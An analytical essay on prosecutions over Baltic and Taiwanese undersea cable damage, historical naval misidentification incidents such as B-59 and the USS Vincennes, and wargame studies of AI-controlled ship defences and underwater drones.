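In November 2026 the court sentenced the *Fitburg*'s captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months. They must also pay about €1.9 million in damages, according to Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing. The court concluded that the act was meant to do as much harm to society as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage.

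That is a strong conclusion, given that the prosecution had not alleged that the captain ordered the anchor down or that the bosun helped to lower it. The court reasoned that both must have known it was down, that the captain accepted this, and that the bosun helped to keep the ship going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. This is good evidence that they knowingly dragged the anchor but weaker evidence of why they did it, and the appeal may test that part of the verdict.

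The verdict also does not show that Russia ordered anything. *Приговор по делу Fitburg показал, почему каждый обрыв кабеля в Балтике вызывает* (Савенко, 2026), published on a Russian news site, argues that neither the captain's nationality nor the port of departure identifies anyone who ordered the damage. A Russian outlet has an obvious interest in saying so, but the court's public statement does not establish a role for the Russian state either.

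The *Yi Peng 3* case shows how much an investigation depends on access to the ship. The ship dragged its anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles, more than twice as far as the *Fitburg*, according to AP's *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea*. An expert cited by Lloyd's List thought it "highly implausible" that a crew would fail to notice for so long. The Finnish court's reasoning about the *Fitburg* seems to apply at least as well here. But Chinese authorities led the inspection, Sweden took part as an observer, and the visit was rushed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Sweden's accident investigators could not determine "with certainty" whether the ship had damaged the cables on purpose.

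News outlets summarised that result in opposite ways. DW reported that the investigation had failed to find evidence of intent, while The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* emphasised that sabotage was still possible. Both reports were accurate, and a government could have cited DW's to drop the matter or The Record's to accuse someone.

In the *Hong Tai 58* case, the captain admitted ordering the crew to drop anchor but said he had only been negligent. The ship's electronic chart marked the cable, and the authorities had declared the area a no-anchoring zone, according to Chinascope's *CNA*. The court found that he had damaged the cable on purpose. Investigators had the ship, the crew and the captain's admission about the anchor, but the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan deported the other seven crew members without charge for lack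 of evidence.

Swedish prosecutors concluded that the *Vezhen*'s anchor had broken the cable, but they blamed a combination of weather, equipment problems and the crew's actions, according to Савенко. The case did not end in a conviction, although the physical link between ship and damage was about as clear as in the Finnish and Taiwanese cases that did.

### Who may investigate

Intent also affects which country can prosecute a crew. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the crew members' home countries may prosecute them for an "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. The Helsinki District Court applied that rule to the *Eagle S* and dismissed the case in October 2025. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the appeal in August 2026 was mainly about whether damage to cables can count as such an incident.

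Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* that the Helsinki Court of Appeal accepted that the first fall of the anchor could have been an accident. But the court did not consider it an accident that the crew then kept sailing and wrongly told the authorities that both anchors were up. The three officers have since left Finland, so a trial may never establish what they knew.

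A coastal state may need to show that the damage was more than an accident before it can prosecute, but much of the evidence is on the ship. If it lets the ship go, it depends on the flag state. In the *Newnew Polar Bear* case, the captain was accused of recklessness, according to Reuters' *Chinese captain pleads not guilty to damage charge in Baltic Sea cable* (2026). Hong Kong dropped the charge in November 2026 because prosecutors could not locate key witnesses. The damage had occurred more than three years earlier and cost tens of millions of euros. Mok reports that the captain was fined about $500 for breaking navigation rules.

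### What officials believe

Officials who suspect sabotage point to a pattern of incidents. After the two cables in the *Yi Peng 3* case broke, Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, cited the damage and other recent events when speaking of "hybrid intimidation attempts" by the Kremlin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe nations investigate cut cables in the Baltic Sea*. The German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea* cites NATO's 2023 warning that Russia was "actively mapping" undersea infrastructure, but calls the public evidence of Russian involvement inconclusive.

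Other officials came to believe that the damage was accidental. Newstalk ZB carried a Washington Post report, citing American and European officials, that investigations by the United States and half a dozen European security services had found no sign of intent or of orders from Moscow. Intercepted communications and other secret intelligence suggested that inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships had caused the damage. The Record reported a further reason for doubt from a Norwegian official, who said Russia would be unlikely to risk its own oil exports through the Baltic.

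Data Center Dynamics reported that one European official disagreed and said there was evidence against the accident theory, but would not elaborate. Outsiders cannot check either side's secret evidence. More officials support the accident theory, including officials from several countries that would gain politically from exposing Russian sabotage, and the condition of the *Eagle S* fits it well. But The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage* and the Washington Post report both predate the *Fitburg* case, which makes it harder to explain every Baltic incident by poor seamanship, though a crew can act deliberately without orders from a government.

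Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counted an average of seven or eight cable incidents a year near the island's coast over four years, and attributed 38.3 per cent of them to dragged anchors. That is about three anchor incidents a year, so a broken cable is not in itself a sign of an attack. But the figure includes anchors that crews dragged on purpose, so it cannot serve as a base rate for accidents.

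### Acting too soon and acting too late

The times given in the *Eagle S* judgment make it possible to estimate what a faster response would have saved. EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, failed at 12.26 pm. Finnish authorities called the ship at 3.20 pm and received the false answer about the anchors. The next cable broke at 6.04 pm, and three more broke in the following 40 minutes. The crew raised the chain at about 6.50 pm, on Finnish orders.

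If the authorities had sent a helicopter to check the answer, it would have had more than two and a half hours to get there before the next break, though in fading light. It could have saved four telecoms cables, but would probably have prevented only a small part of the financial loss. The owners of EstLink 2 are claiming about €105 million. Prosecutors estimate losses of at least €1 million from the telecoms cables, and Elisa, which owned two of the four, is claiming about €287,000. Only a warning before 12.26 pm, the kind Nordic Warden is supposed to give, could have prevented the damage to EstLink 2.

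Stopping a ship can be worthwhile even on fairly weak evidence, by the same cost comparison used earlier for submarine alerts. Holding an innocent ship for a week would cost €140,000, assuming €20,000 a day, while repairing EstLink 2 cost about €55 million. On money alone, stopping a ship heading for such a cable would pay if there were more than about a 1 in 400 chance that it was about to break the cable.

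A bigger risk than money is that a routine check on a merchant ship can bring armed forces into contact. In May 2025, when Estonia tried to inspect the *Jaguar*, a shadow fleet tanker, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace. No cable was involved, but a false alert from an AIS scorer could lead to the same kind of encounter. If governments boarded every ship with a risk above 1 in 400, almost all the ships they boarded would be harmless.

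A radio call takes almost no effort and is a sensible response to a weak alert. The crew's response can also become evidence. The appeal court's decision on the *Eagle S* was based largely on what the crew did after the call, and the court in the *Fitburg* case counted the two hours of sailing after first contact against the bosun. A patrol can then check whether the anchor is up. If it is down, the authorities have a good reason to order the crew to stop and raise it, whatever the crew intended. Finland practised boarding a vessel in September 2026, according to Reuters.

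Accusing a government requires much more evidence than ordering a crew to raise an anchor, and politicians have sometimes spoken long before they had that evidence. The Christian Science Monitor reports that on 19 November 2024, the day after the second cable broke in the *Yi Peng 3* case, Poland's foreign minister threatened to close Russian consulates if Russia kept committing sabotage in Europe. He was speaking about sabotage in general, and European officials had not directly accused Russia of cutting the cables. Five months later, Swedish investigators still could not tell whether the Chinese ship's crew had acted on purpose.

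## Past incidents in which navies misread a contact or a machine

None of the cable cases led to fighting, and investigators had months to work out what had happened, whereas crews at sea often have only minutes. Some crews have attacked the wrong target, and at least one captain came close to using a nuclear weapon. Better recognition software would have helped with only some of these mistakes, because they had very different causes.

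### Submarine B-59 in 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. The captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull. The Americans planned to drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" to tell any submarine they found to surface. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said they never received it.

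On 27 October American ships and aircraft caught one of the four submarines, B-59. Their sensors worked well. After the explosive signals went off, sonar picked up hatches slamming shut, which convinced the helicopter's crew that they had found a submarine.

The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 did not know that the explosions were signals. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, the officer in charge of radio interception, says it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45 degrees, and officers were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. According to Orlov, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then consulted two other officers, calmed down and surfaced.

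Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, Savitsky thought the low-flying American aircraft were attacking and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer blocking the ladder delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back.

The National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public account. He described searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells fired past the submarine and a captain too dazzled to understand what was happening, but he mentioned a mistaken dive and attack only as something that could have happened. Orlov says Savitsky gave his order directly to the officer in charge of the torpedo, while Ketov says the order never reached that officer. It is therefore fairly certain that Savitsky thought he might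 be at war, but unclear how close he came to firing.

The Americans meant the explosions as a harmless instruction, so a launch would clearly have been inadvertent escalation. John Peterson, an American officer in the hunt, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different inside the submarine.

### Mink, herring and submarines off Sweden

In 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near a secret naval base in south-eastern Sweden, so the Swedish Navy had good reason to expect others. According to Bellamy's *Furry clue in mystery of Baltic prowlers*, Sweden received more than 6,000 reports of intruding submarines between then and 1994, an average of more than one a day.

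During a hunt in Hårsfjärden, a bay near Stockholm, in October 1982, the Swedish Navy used 47 depth charges and five mines. According to the Naval Submarine League, a government commission concluded that six submarines had been involved, three of them very small. One recording from the hunt, 3 minutes and 47 seconds long, remained controversial for decades. The Swedish Armed Forces announced in *New analysis of sounds from submarine hunt* (2008) that they had asked the defence research agency FOI to study the tapes again. FOI compared the recording with the sound of the *Amalia*, a taxi boat that had been in the area that day, and found that the boat was probably the source.

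Analysts had also treated a sound called compressed cavitation as a sign of submarines. Cavitation is the noise of bubbles collapsing, usually around a propeller. In July 1994 a new detection system in the archipelago led to a closer investigation, which indicated that swimming mink were making the sound. The Armed Forces then had to revise many of their earlier assessments (Brändström, 2003, *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten*).

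Newspapers often confused the mink sound with another, the "typical sound". FV-Nytt's *Incidenter i luften* (1992), an article in a Swedish military magazine, reported about 40 recordings of the typical sound since 1984, roughly half of them accompanied by other technical evidence of a submarine. Herring later became the favoured explanation. *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release* (2003) describes how frightened herring release gas. According to IFLScience's *For 15 Years Sweden Thought Enemy Submarines Were Invading Its Territory*, a researcher called Wahlberg squeezed a shop-bought herring and produced a sound that matched the Navy's. This match is good evidence that herring can make the sound, but weaker evidence that they made it in all 40 recordings.

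Some of the intruders were probably real. Bellamy reports that a later commission accepted several sonar detections, including those of craft about 30 metres long in 1988 and 1992, but found too little evidence to blame Russia.

A Swedish government inquiry (2001) describes how the Navy's method for finding submarines could produce its own confirmation. Analysts used the times and places of earlier suspected intrusions to forecast the next ones. The Navy concentrated ships and sensors there and often reported signs of a submarine within a couple of days. The analysts counted these signs as proof of the forecast and could use them in the next one. But more people listening in one place will hear more strange sounds, and the search itself may cause some of them. The inquiry warned that such a closed system could lose contact with reality, since the same group made and judged the forecasts and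 secrecy kept most outsiders from checking its work.

Secrecy again limited outside checks in 2014. Swedish Armed Forces' *Confirmed submarine in the Stockholm archipelago* (2014) gave an observation from the military's own sensors the highest grade of certainty but withheld the details. Some of the weaker evidence available to the public proved wrong. Swedish Armed Forces' *We are absolutely sure of our conclusion* (2015) reclassified one photograph as showing a civilian working ship, and a widely discussed sound recording turned out to come from a Swedish source. But Corporal Frisk (2016), a defence blog, points out that the recording was not among the 21 reports, out of about 300, that the military had found particularly interesting. Tracing it to a Swedish source therefore did little to show whether a submarine had been there.

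### False contacts in the Falklands

Phillips wrote that in the Falklands War of 1982, the British used up their torpedoes on suspected submarines without hitting one. At least one Argentine submarine, the *San Luis*, was a real threat. It got close enough to fire torpedoes at British ships, but the torpedoes malfunctioned, and the submarine returned home undamaged.

The British wasted ammunition and time on false contacts, but attacking them did not escalate the conflict, because the two countries were already at war. In Sweden a false contact could lead to a diplomatic accusation against the Soviet Union, and a depth charge could have killed the crew of a foreign submarine in peacetime.

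### USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a radar and weapon-control system that can track many aircraft at once. Investigators could compare Aegis's recordings with what the crew remembered. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system tracked the airliner correctly. The aircraft climbed throughout its flight, stayed inside its air corridor and answered radio queries with a civilian code.

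The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airfield and had to move the setting by hand to follow the airliner. The equipment briefly received a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but the F-14 label remained.

A sailor then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without checking his own screen. Three other sailors also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure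 an attack has begun may disregard data that do not fit.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought correcting it probably would not have changed the decision. The captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards him from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering warnings. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal.

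The timing gives Crist's view some support. The captain had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He also had less than a minute left to decide, which fits Crowe's explanation.

An earlier mistake had made the crew more willing to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in error. The Navy then revised its rules to emphasise that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. This reduced the risk of another *Stark* but increased the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft, much as lowering a classifier's threshold reduces missed threats but increases false alarms.

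The first public account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe originally described the airliner as diving and outside its corridor. The government corrected this about six weeks later. If Iran had planned a military response before then, it would have had good reason to think the United States was lying, though US officials may only have repeated the crew's mistake.

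### Two friendly aircraft

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was practising with its Phalanx gun west of Hawaii, using a target towed by an American A-6 aircraft. The gun hit the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered fire too early, while the aircraft was still in the gun's zone of fire. Phalanx cannot reliably recognise friendly aircraft, so the ship's crew has to keep them out of that zone.

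In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked American ships in the region more than 200 times.

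TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they marked the jets as "unknown".

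The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, whereas the *Gettysburg* crew did not realise that much of their data was missing or out of date. The investigators still judged that the *Gettysburg*'s captain had enough information to know he should not fire. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. For almost five minutes after the first report of a possible mistake, an officer responsible for the group's operations gave no order to stop firing.

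The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. It does not mention the faulty equipment, although Navy officials told TWZ that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that other crews needed more practice, and would not learn that their equipment might have the same fault.

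### The drone that China seized, and the CNA study

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while a US survey ship was recovering it. China called the drone a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful and said the drone was a "sovereign immune vessel", with the same protection from seizure as a warship. China returned it within days.

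The two governments disagreed about what one country may do to another's uncrewed vehicle, a dispute that could arise without either misreading a sensor. CNA uses the seizure as an example in its study of uncrewed systems and escalation, requested by US Fleet Forces Command. The study focused on how equipment expected between 2017 and 2025 would affect rivalry at sea short of war.

CNA also found that uncrewed systems may encourage deliberate escalation, because a government can act without risking its people. A navy may lose control of its actions if an operator in another region does not know the local commander's orders. A valuable or secret vehicle may be worth fighting over even if no one is hurt. People may also take less care near a machine and forget that the other side's response could threaten more than the machine.

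The published summary does not show how many past operations the researchers reviewed or how often each effect occurred. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these effects are possible than that uncrewed systems make escalation more likely overall. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* was similarly cautious in 2018, finding that people did not understand the effects of aerial drones well or consistently.

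### What caused the errors and what AI would change

The table gives the main cause of each incident, though most had several, and a rough judgement of how AI would have affected it.

| Incident | Main cause | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Signals whose meaning the submarine's crew did not know | Little |
| Swedish hunts, 1980s and early 1990s | Wrong classification, which further searches seemed to confirm | Could help or make it worse |
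| Falklands, 1982 | Wrong classification | Could help |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Misread displays | Could help, but simpler software might be enough |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | An order to fire given too early | Could help if the gun recognised aircraft |
| Underwater drone, 2016 | Unclear rules about machines | Little |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Missing or outdated data, and a crew unaware of it | Depends on whether the software detects faulty inputs |

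A good classifier could have saved the British some torpedoes by telling submarines from whales and wrecks. But the South Atlantic was unfamiliar to the British, and the laboratory tests suggest that classifiers do worse in unfamiliar waters.

The Swedish case shows the danger of mislabelled training data. A classifier built in Sweden in 1990 would have been trained on recordings of mink labelled as submarines. It could have learned to recognise mink very well and report each one as a submarine with high confidence. Testing it on other recordings from the same library would not have exposed the error, even without data leakage, because those labels would have been wrong too. The new detection system in 1994 led to the correction by giving analysts different evidence about the source of the sound.

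AI could also speed up the loop that the Swedish inquiry described. Software that chooses where to search and then retrains on what the search finds could repeat in days a process that took the Swedish Navy years. A navy could guard against this by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places and counting the suspicious sounds they hear. If the random patrols heard as many as the targeted ones, the software's forecasts would be no better than chance.

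On the *Vincennes*, a simple program could have compared successive altitudes and displayed the word "climbing". Crowe recommended a display of this kind. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. A modern classifier could weigh the civilian code, the air corridor and the flight schedule together. But if it gave much weight to the stray military code, it too might have misidentified the airliner as an F-14. Officers who did not check a sailor's report against their own screens might not have checked the software's output either.

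Software on the *Gettysburg* would have needed to show the crew when it had last received good identification data. It might also have detected that the two contacts were approaching the carrier the way returning jets do. Without such checks, it could have labelled them as missiles for the same reasons the crew did. If the ship had been firing automatically, it could have fired at many more aircraft in five minutes without an order to stop.

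Better recognition does not help a submarine crew interpret an explosion, or settle who may pick up a drone. It may even lead to more encounters like the one with B-59, because a navy that finds more submarines can chase more of them. Agreed signals and rules are a more direct remedy, and CNAS (2024) has proposed extending American and Chinese agreements to uncrewed craft.

### Restraint leaves few records

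These incidents are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* fired, the crew of another American warship warned off an Iranian F-14 they considered a possible threat, and nobody died. The next day, the crew of the frigate USS *Sides* judged the airliner harmless seconds before the *Vincennes* launched its missiles, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Both decisions are in the public record mainly because investigators were studying the shootdown.

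Navies may also hide near misses. The Soviet commanders' report on their voyage to Cuba left out the incident on B-59, which they tried to keep secret for almost 40 years. The public record therefore probably understates both the number of dangerous misunderstandings and the number of times that crews waited and were right.

These incidents show how errors happen but not how often. The air traffic control centre in Oman handled about 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July 1988, a rate of about 92,000 a year. American ships shot down one airliner during the roughly 15 months in which they escorted tankers through the Gulf. These figures do not give a usable error rate, because many of those flights never came near a warship. To calculate one, a navy would have to record every contact that a crew considered attacking, both those it attacked and those it left alone. Navies can record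 both in wargames, but players may act differently because they know that nobody will die.

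## Wargame experiments with automated ship defence and underwater drones

In a wargame, people play commanders or officials in an invented crisis while the organisers record what they decide. The organisers can run the same crisis many times and change one detail. Several groups have run games about automated weapons and drones at sea since 2020. The results give some evidence on whether people who doubt a machine's quality become more careful with it, which past incidents cannot settle.

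### An AI weapon with two levels of accuracy

The most direct test is *Human vs. Machine*, a study from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and formed 48 teams. Each team played the senior officials who advise the US president.

The game is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has held exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and an American carrier group has arrived near the Taiwan Strait. Boats of China's maritime militia, whose crews are fishermen working for the state, manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships. Chinese fighter jets fly over and lock their missile systems on to the ships. When a destroyer with mechanical trouble tries to leave for port, the militia fires light weapons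 at a helicopter bringing more security staff to the destroyer. There are no casualties, and the American commander holds fire.

The commander then asks for permission to switch on an AI system that would link all the group's defences, tell friend from foe and choose which targets to fire at first. *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the Hoover Institution's slides for the players, describes a system that has passed every required test but has never been used in a crisis. It can wait for a person to approve each shot or fire by itself, which makes the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

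Each team could choose one or more of seven orders, which ranged from firing at any Chinese vessel that came close to holding fire at all costs. Three of the orders set out who would be in control. Under one, the AI would choose the target and fire. Under another, the AI would choose the target and a person would fire. Under the third, a person would do both.

The researchers randomly varied what teams read about the system's accuracy and the crew's training. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. Some read that the crew had done computer-based training and that only some members had hands-on practice. Others read that the crew was well trained and that the evaluation had included stressful conditions much like those of the crisis.

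The second half of the game began with a scripted accident. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer connected to the AI system opened fire on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, so the accident is not evidence about the players' judgement or about how often such systems fail. Each team then had to respond to one of two Chinese reactions, again chosen at random. In one, China claimed the waters around Taiwan as its own and moved to take control of flights to and from the island. In the other, it condemned the shooting but called for calm, and the boats around the carrier group withdrew.

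China's behaviour affected what the teams chose. The accuracy of the AI system and the training of its crew had no detectable effect.

### What 48 teams can and cannot show

A result like this does not prove that the players ignored accuracy, because the experiment may have been too small to detect its effect. If the researchers split the 48 teams evenly, they compared 24 with 24. Suppose that 60 per cent of all such teams would let an accurate system choose targets, and 40 per cent would let an inaccurate one. An experiment of this size would detect that difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance, less than a third of the time. The researchers would have needed about 190 teams for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 48 teams, they would have had that chance only if the true difference was about 40 percentage points or more.

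The experiment was large enough to detect the effect of China's behaviour, so accuracy probably mattered much less to the players than what China did. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the accuracy figure was a single line in a long briefing, while the two versions of China differed in almost everything a government would care about.

The teams may also have noticed the accuracy figure and reasonably decided that neither version was good enough to fire by itself. If "hundreds of incidents" means 300, a system that is 99 per cent accurate would make about three mistakes, with about a 95 per cent chance of making at least one. A system that is 95 per cent accurate would make about 15. Some of these mistakes might be missed attacks rather than shots at harmless boats, but an overall accuracy figure does not separate the two.

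The experiment also differs from the problem that navies have, because Lamparth and colleagues tested how people respond to a known difference in quality. The players received a figure and an assurance that the system had passed its tests, and had no particular reason to distrust either. The US Navy's mine-hunting package, however, went into service without a published detection rate. People could respond differently when nobody knows the quality of the system.

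The researchers also had three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate the teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, unlike the humans, changed its choices when the crew's training changed. Describing every simulated player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no detectable difference, so these models were poor substitutes for people with different temperaments. All three are now long out of date, and the results are weak evidence about current models. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how George Mason University had already adapted the game in December 2023 to compare a human team with generative AI.

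### Players who insisted on human approval

The Hoover Institution has kept running the game, sometimes with the players on the Chinese side. Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, took part in Washington in autumn 2025 with a group of political staff and China specialists. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recounts that his team played generals advising Xi Jinping. Their fleet had a new AI defence system that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

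After a tense discussion, the team switched the system on but put a human in the loop. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the people on board. Soon the two countries were close to war.

The team chose to use the system and to require human approval. The organisers wrote the malfunction into the scenario, so it is not evidence that human approval fails in practice. Such a system could fire on the wrong ship because the software fires without permission, a fault that engineers can look for. It could also do so because an officer approves a wrong recommendation, much as officers on the USS *Vincennes* accepted a wrong report about an airliner's altitude.

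According to Keating, every group in the game chose human approval and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became, even though the organisers had assured them that the system was reliable. In a podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), he said that players badly wanted to pass some of the work to a machine because there were so many ships about and the rules for using force were unclear. But they also thought that giving up control was itself an escalation, which the other side would find provocative.

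This is one participant's account, and he had agreed not to quote the others. It still suggests that players can be cautious about the system regardless of its test results, which the Stanford experiment could easily have missed. If nearly all players want a person to approve each shot, whether they hear that the system is 80 or 97 per cent accurate, changing the figure will not change their orders.

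Specialists may also be warier than the people who would use such a system. Keating mentioned research in which West Point cadets who had taken an AI course were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily. A tired watch officer without that training might approve any recommendation that appears on the screen.

### Doubt about a rival's machines

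*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that CSIS ran in early 2023 with a total of 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers invented the countries so that the players' opinions of real ones would interfere less.

CSIS divided the players at random between two rooms and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. It told one group how much Purple used AI and the other that this was unknown. Each player then picked three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic measures, instead of relying on military ones alone.

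Their discussions did differ. Players who did not know how capable Purple's AI was worried more about the uncertainty. They wanted more diplomatic contact and wanted each side to understand what the other's AI could do. They also recommended more surveillance to reduce the uncertainty, although some feared that Purple would see the surveillance as preparation for an attack.

CSIS interprets the lack of a difference as evidence that AI does not inherently make escalation more likely. The design offers little support for this because both groups faced a rival that used AI. In addition, with about 15 players in each group, only a difference of more than 35 percentage points in their choices would have been statistically significant. CSIS still expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

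The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution used a wargame to study uncrewed craft that get in each other's way. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines during a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States and China both have large fleets of underwater, surface and aerial drones in the area, some remotely controlled and others controlled by AI. The players, who were experts in the field, had to judge which safety rules would help.

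They concluded that the United States should adopt rules for its own drones even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who organised the game, argued that the US Navy would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its drones to behave that way anyway. Adopting the rules would also remove one source of confusion, but the other is hard to remove. His report on the project, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), explains that an outsider cannot easily verify whether a craft is autonomous or when its program would allow it to shoot.

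These players responded to doubt by trying to make their own machines predictable. But in *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) writes that scenario exercises suggest such rules may not work in a full-blown crisis, when misunderstandings do most harm. He sees some compensation, because in such a crisis both sides could attack drones as a step short of killing people, and might find it easier to back down afterwards.

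*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an earlier RAND game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which gives reason to worry about machines even when they work as intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, which fits Keating's impression that people see automation as a provocation. But if, as Shugart writes, a rival cannot verify how autonomous a system is, it may miss the warning or believe that a person is still in control when nobody is.

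RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The study's findings are mostly about speed and signalling, so they do not show whether the players would have been more careful with machines they thought inaccurate.

### A frigate sunk by an unknown attacker

The Atlantic Council's game is the closest to undersea warfare. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes two days of play in November 2025. One team played the United States, another played China, and a control team ran the game and decided the results of each move. The players included former American military, intelligence and defence officials, scholars and people from industry. They explored what AI-controlled underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres could do in a conflict over Taiwan.

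The organisers opened with a scripted crisis in which a Chinese military aircraft crashed after colliding with a Taiwanese drone. China's team then chose to impose a quarantine, forcing ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to stop on the mainland for inspection. The American team sent surveillance craft into the area, including underwater drones. The US government operated a few of these deniably, and private contractors and research bodies operated others.

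In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coastguard vessel. Shortly afterwards the frigate exploded and sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. Garlauskas does not identify the attacker, or say whether a player or the control team decided on the attack. China's team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and fired on bases in Taiwan. By the end of the third turn, the two countries were fighting with no end in sight.

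China's team assumed the weapon was American, and that assumption mattered a great deal. Drew Holliday, a former American intelligence officer who led the team, writes that China would probably treat an attack by Taiwan's own drones as part of a domestic conflict and might avoid hitting American forces in return. An attack by American drones would probably lead to a larger exchange of fire. If the weapon in the game was Taiwanese, the team was wrong about the fact that matters most for escalation. Players in this position have to decide without knowing whose weapon it was, as a real government might.

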